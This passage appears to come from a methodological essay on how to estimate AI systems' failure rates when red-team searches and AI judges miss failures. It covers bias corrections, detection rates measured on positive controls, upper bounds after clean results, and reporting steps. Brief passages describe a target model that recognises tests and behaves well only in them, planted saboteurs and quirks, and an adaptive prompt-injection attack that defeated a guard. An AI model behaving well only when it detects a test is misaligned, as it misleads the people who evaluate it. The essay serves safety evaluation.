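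A judge's error rates may not transfer between models either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same judge error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

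With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, starts from human grades for a sample of each model's answers and refines them with the judge's verdicts. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends checking that the judge grades both models about equally well before sharing error rates between them. This check isn't sufficient. On mathematics questions it found no problem, but the shared correction still produced a clear difference of 9 points when the true difference was 0.3.

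People can measure judge errors on the system under test by grading a random sample of its replies, but this won't tell them how many failures the search never triggered, because those failures aren't among the replies.

A detection rate measured on a control should transfer to the real system if the tester uses the same search, number of attempts, perturbation budget and judge, and if the control's failures are about as hard to find as the real system's. The last condition is the hardest to check. For quirks planted in language models, the detection rate ranged from 11% to 41% depending on the training method. If the real system has been trained against the search or similar attacks, the tester has reason to measure the rate again on a control with the same training.

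The corrected estimate can be too low when the target recognises tests, even if its failures match the control's. Kaur notes that a detection rate measured on a control is then too high for the target. Suppose the search finds 60% of failures in a control that never hides them, but the target recognises half the tests and behaves well in those. The search then finds 30% of the target's failures, and correcting with the 60% rate gives half the true failure rate.

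### When the search finds nothing

If a search finds no failures, dividing the observed failure rate by the search's detection rate still gives zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. An automated check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, so the check's measured sensitivity was zero. If it also raised no false alarms, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

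An AI judge had flagged many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it reported a suspected bug in 125. But the check didn't use these reports and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. Planting a few ordering errors would have exposed this fault before anyone relied on the check.

If a search can find failures but found none, the tester can still calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose each of n independent cases fails with probability p and the search never misses a failure. A clean result then has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this 5%:

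n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 cases with no failures, the limit is 0.3%.

If the search finds a failure with probability s when there is one, each case reveals a failure with probability p × s. The limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

If 1,000 cases turn up no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5% with a detection rate of 60% and 5% with a detection rate of 6%. A cautious tester would use the lower end of the detection rate's interval. In the first example that was 45%, which gives a limit of 0.67%. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses a more general version of this calculation that also allows for false positives.

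The rule holds only if the cases are independent and the detection rate is accurate for this system's failures. A search might have a detection rate of 60% because it always finds one kind of failure and never finds another. If the system has only the second kind, the search will never find a failure, and the calculated limit will keep falling as the tester runs more cases.

Vets face a similar problem when declaring a region free of a cattle disease. Meletis and colleagues explain that vets first assume the infection is present in at least some small share of animals, called the design prevalence, and then calculate how likely the survey was to miss it. With a design prevalence of 1% and a perfect test, testing 300 animals leaves a 5% chance of missing the infection. If the test detects only 60% of infected animals, that chance rises to 16%, and vets would have to test 498 animals to bring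 it back down to 5%.

The probability that the region is free of the infection also depends on what the vets believed before the survey. If they thought infection at the design prevalence was as likely as no infection, the clean survey with the 60% test raises that probability to 86%. If they thought there was a 90% chance of infection, the same survey raises it only to 40%.

### How much a clean result should count

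Kaur applies similar reasoning to red teaming. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure reports a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that it reports one in an acceptably safe system. A set of n independent clean results multiplies the odds that the system is safe by

[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)]ⁿ

If the attack success rate is 90% on unsafe systems (q₁) and 10% on safe ones (q₀), one clean result multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the same increase would take about 4,400 clean replies if the unsafe system failed once in 1,000 prompts and the safe one once in 2,000. If q₁ is 90% but q₀ is 85%, one clean result multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and five multiply them by less than nine. A high attack success rate on unsafe systems is not enough to make a clean result informative.

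The value of q₀ depends on what the tester means by safe. Kaur's definition allows a safe system to fail occasionally. If instead a single genuine failure would make the system unacceptable, q₀ includes only false alarms, and checking each reported failure by hand can bring q₀ close to zero.

The strength of evidence needed to release a model depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Test results without failures must then raise the odds of safety to 100 to 1. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 independent prompts if an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and a safe one fails half as often, and 92,097 if the unsafe rate is 1 in 10,000. If the safe model never failed, about half as many prompts would be needed in each case.

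Kaur also argues that when the failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure can't double the odds of safety. This holds if the prompts are independent and each reveals a failure at that rate. Importance sampling can make rare failures common during a test, but a clean result is then evidence only against the kinds of failure that the tester sampled heavily.

An expert who makes 100 attempts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial in Kaur's sense. The extra attempts raise q₁ for the whole campaign. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

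Even separate campaigns may not be independent. If q₁ is 60% and false alarms are impossible, one clean campaign multiplies the odds of safety by 2.5. Kaur's formula, which assumes independence, gives a factor of 98 for five clean campaigns. But if every campaign succeeds on the same 60% of unsafe systems and fails on the other 40%, the factor stays at 2.5 however many clean campaigns are run. The modest gain from pooling many runs of Anthropic's auditing agent suggests that shared blind spots are a realistic concern.

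Similar prompts cause a related problem. If prompts come in families of m and replies within a family have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is about

n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 520 prompts in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 274. Using 274 in the rule of three raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.58% to 1.1%. Kaur describes this as an approximation and prefers a model in which the failure rate varies between families. A beta-binomial model with the same correlation gives a limit of 0.82%, so the approximation is too cautious here, though ignoring the similarity within families would be too optimistic.

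These limits apply to ordinary use only if the test prompts represent it. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the queries. Most real queries aren't attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent what attackers send.

### Adding beliefs from outside the test

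Testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates. If a requirement allows one failure in a billion hours of use, then by the rule of three, showing that a system meets it takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000 machines. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) for the general point that showing such reliability is often infeasible.

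Assessors can add other evidence, such as a program's record elsewhere, by stating a prior, which is how likely they thought each failure rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, after k uses without failure, the probability that the next m uses will also succeed is (k + 1)/(k + m + 1). To be 99.01% sure that the next 46 uses will succeed, an assessor needs 4,602 successes in a row.

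Few assessors can justify a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference they state only the beliefs they can defend and use the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives an example of such a belief, which is being 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001.

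In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the assessor keeps only two facts from the uniform prior. The failure rate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being below 1 in 10,000, and a 1 in a million chance of being below 1 in a million. The assessor then needs 46,861 successes to reach the same 99.01% confidence, ten times as many as with the full uniform prior. Their formulas show that the least favourable prior puts nearly all the probability on a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. A system with that rate can pass a fairly long test but still has about a 1% chance of failing during the next 46 uses.

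Stronger beliefs would reduce the testing needed, but the conclusion would depend more on those beliefs. Salako and Muhammad also assume that uses succeed or fail independently, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence had a significant impact. They also treat the recorded failure count as correct, so a tester whose search misses some failures would need more successes.

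### Ranges, margins and minimums

The failure rate can be given as a range, from the share of inputs with a known failure to the share not certified safe, without knowing the search's detection rate. This is often the best choice for a small classifier, although the range can be wide, as it was for Maleki and Adibi's digit network. For a large language model attacked with arbitrary text, no verifier can lower the top of the range below 100%.

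A tester could instead multiply the measured rate by a safety margin, but the margin is only as reliable as the evidence from similar systems used to choose it. A factor of two would have been enough for all five image classifiers whose exact error Tjeng and colleagues computed, since PGD missed at most 43% of the vulnerable images. The review network trained against HotFlip would have needed a factor of 13. No factor would have worked for PIGuard on Gemini, because the fixed attack's measured success rate was zero, while the adaptive attack broke 71% of the scenarios.

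Good-Turing estimates, Lincoln-Petersen estimates and extreme-value forecasts don't need a positive control, but all three can miss a kind of failure that never appeared in the test. The linear correction for attack distances needs exact distances from the same network.

If the tester can't defend a detection rate for the system, it is better to report the confirmed failures as a minimum and give no corrected estimate. A corrected figure of 6.6% for the review network would have been more misleading than "at least 4.1%", because readers would have assumed that the corrected figure already accounted for the failures the search missed.

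### What developers report

Published results often leave out the numbers needed for these corrections. Kaur's preliminary review of nine reports on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of cases. None of the reports described how strongly the outcomes were correlated. Kaur also says developers routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish the detection rate.

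The one exception, in Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, shows why it matters whether a rate is per prompt or per response. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, so the 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't say how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

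The newest report in Kaur's review dates from May 2025, so the review doesn't describe current practice. Some developers published more in 2026, including OpenAI's check of its forecasts against real use and Anthropic's audit of planted saboteurs. These studies evaluate the methods, but someone interpreting a test that found no failures needs that test's detection rate. Fiedler wrote in May 2026 that researchers still commonly report AI judges' verdicts without a correction or a confidence interval.

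### Reporting an incomplete search

A tester could report the result in these steps:

1. Define the failure, the permitted inputs and the unit of counting, such as a request, a reply or a whole campaign.
2. Give the number of cases, the attempts per case and the number of failures. Describe how the search worked and whether developers had trained the system against it.
3. Check the reported failures by hand, or measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on this system's replies.
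4. Run the same search on positive controls and give the count, not just the percentage. Explain why their failures should be about as hard to find as the system's own.
5. If that explanation holds up, give a corrected estimate with an interval that includes the uncertainty from the controls. If it doesn't, give only the minimum.
6. For a clean result, give the upper limit with the detection rate included, and reduce the sample size if the cases are similar.
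7. Say whether the limit or estimate applies to the test cases, to ordinary use or to a determined attacker.

A report on the invented search might read: "With up to 50 attempts per request, the search flagged 200 of 1,000 requests. It found 30 of 50 planted failures and raised false alarms on 5 of 100 requests to a model that always refuses. If the planted failures are as hard to find as real ones, about 27% of the requests can succeed, with a 95% interval of 17% to 37%."
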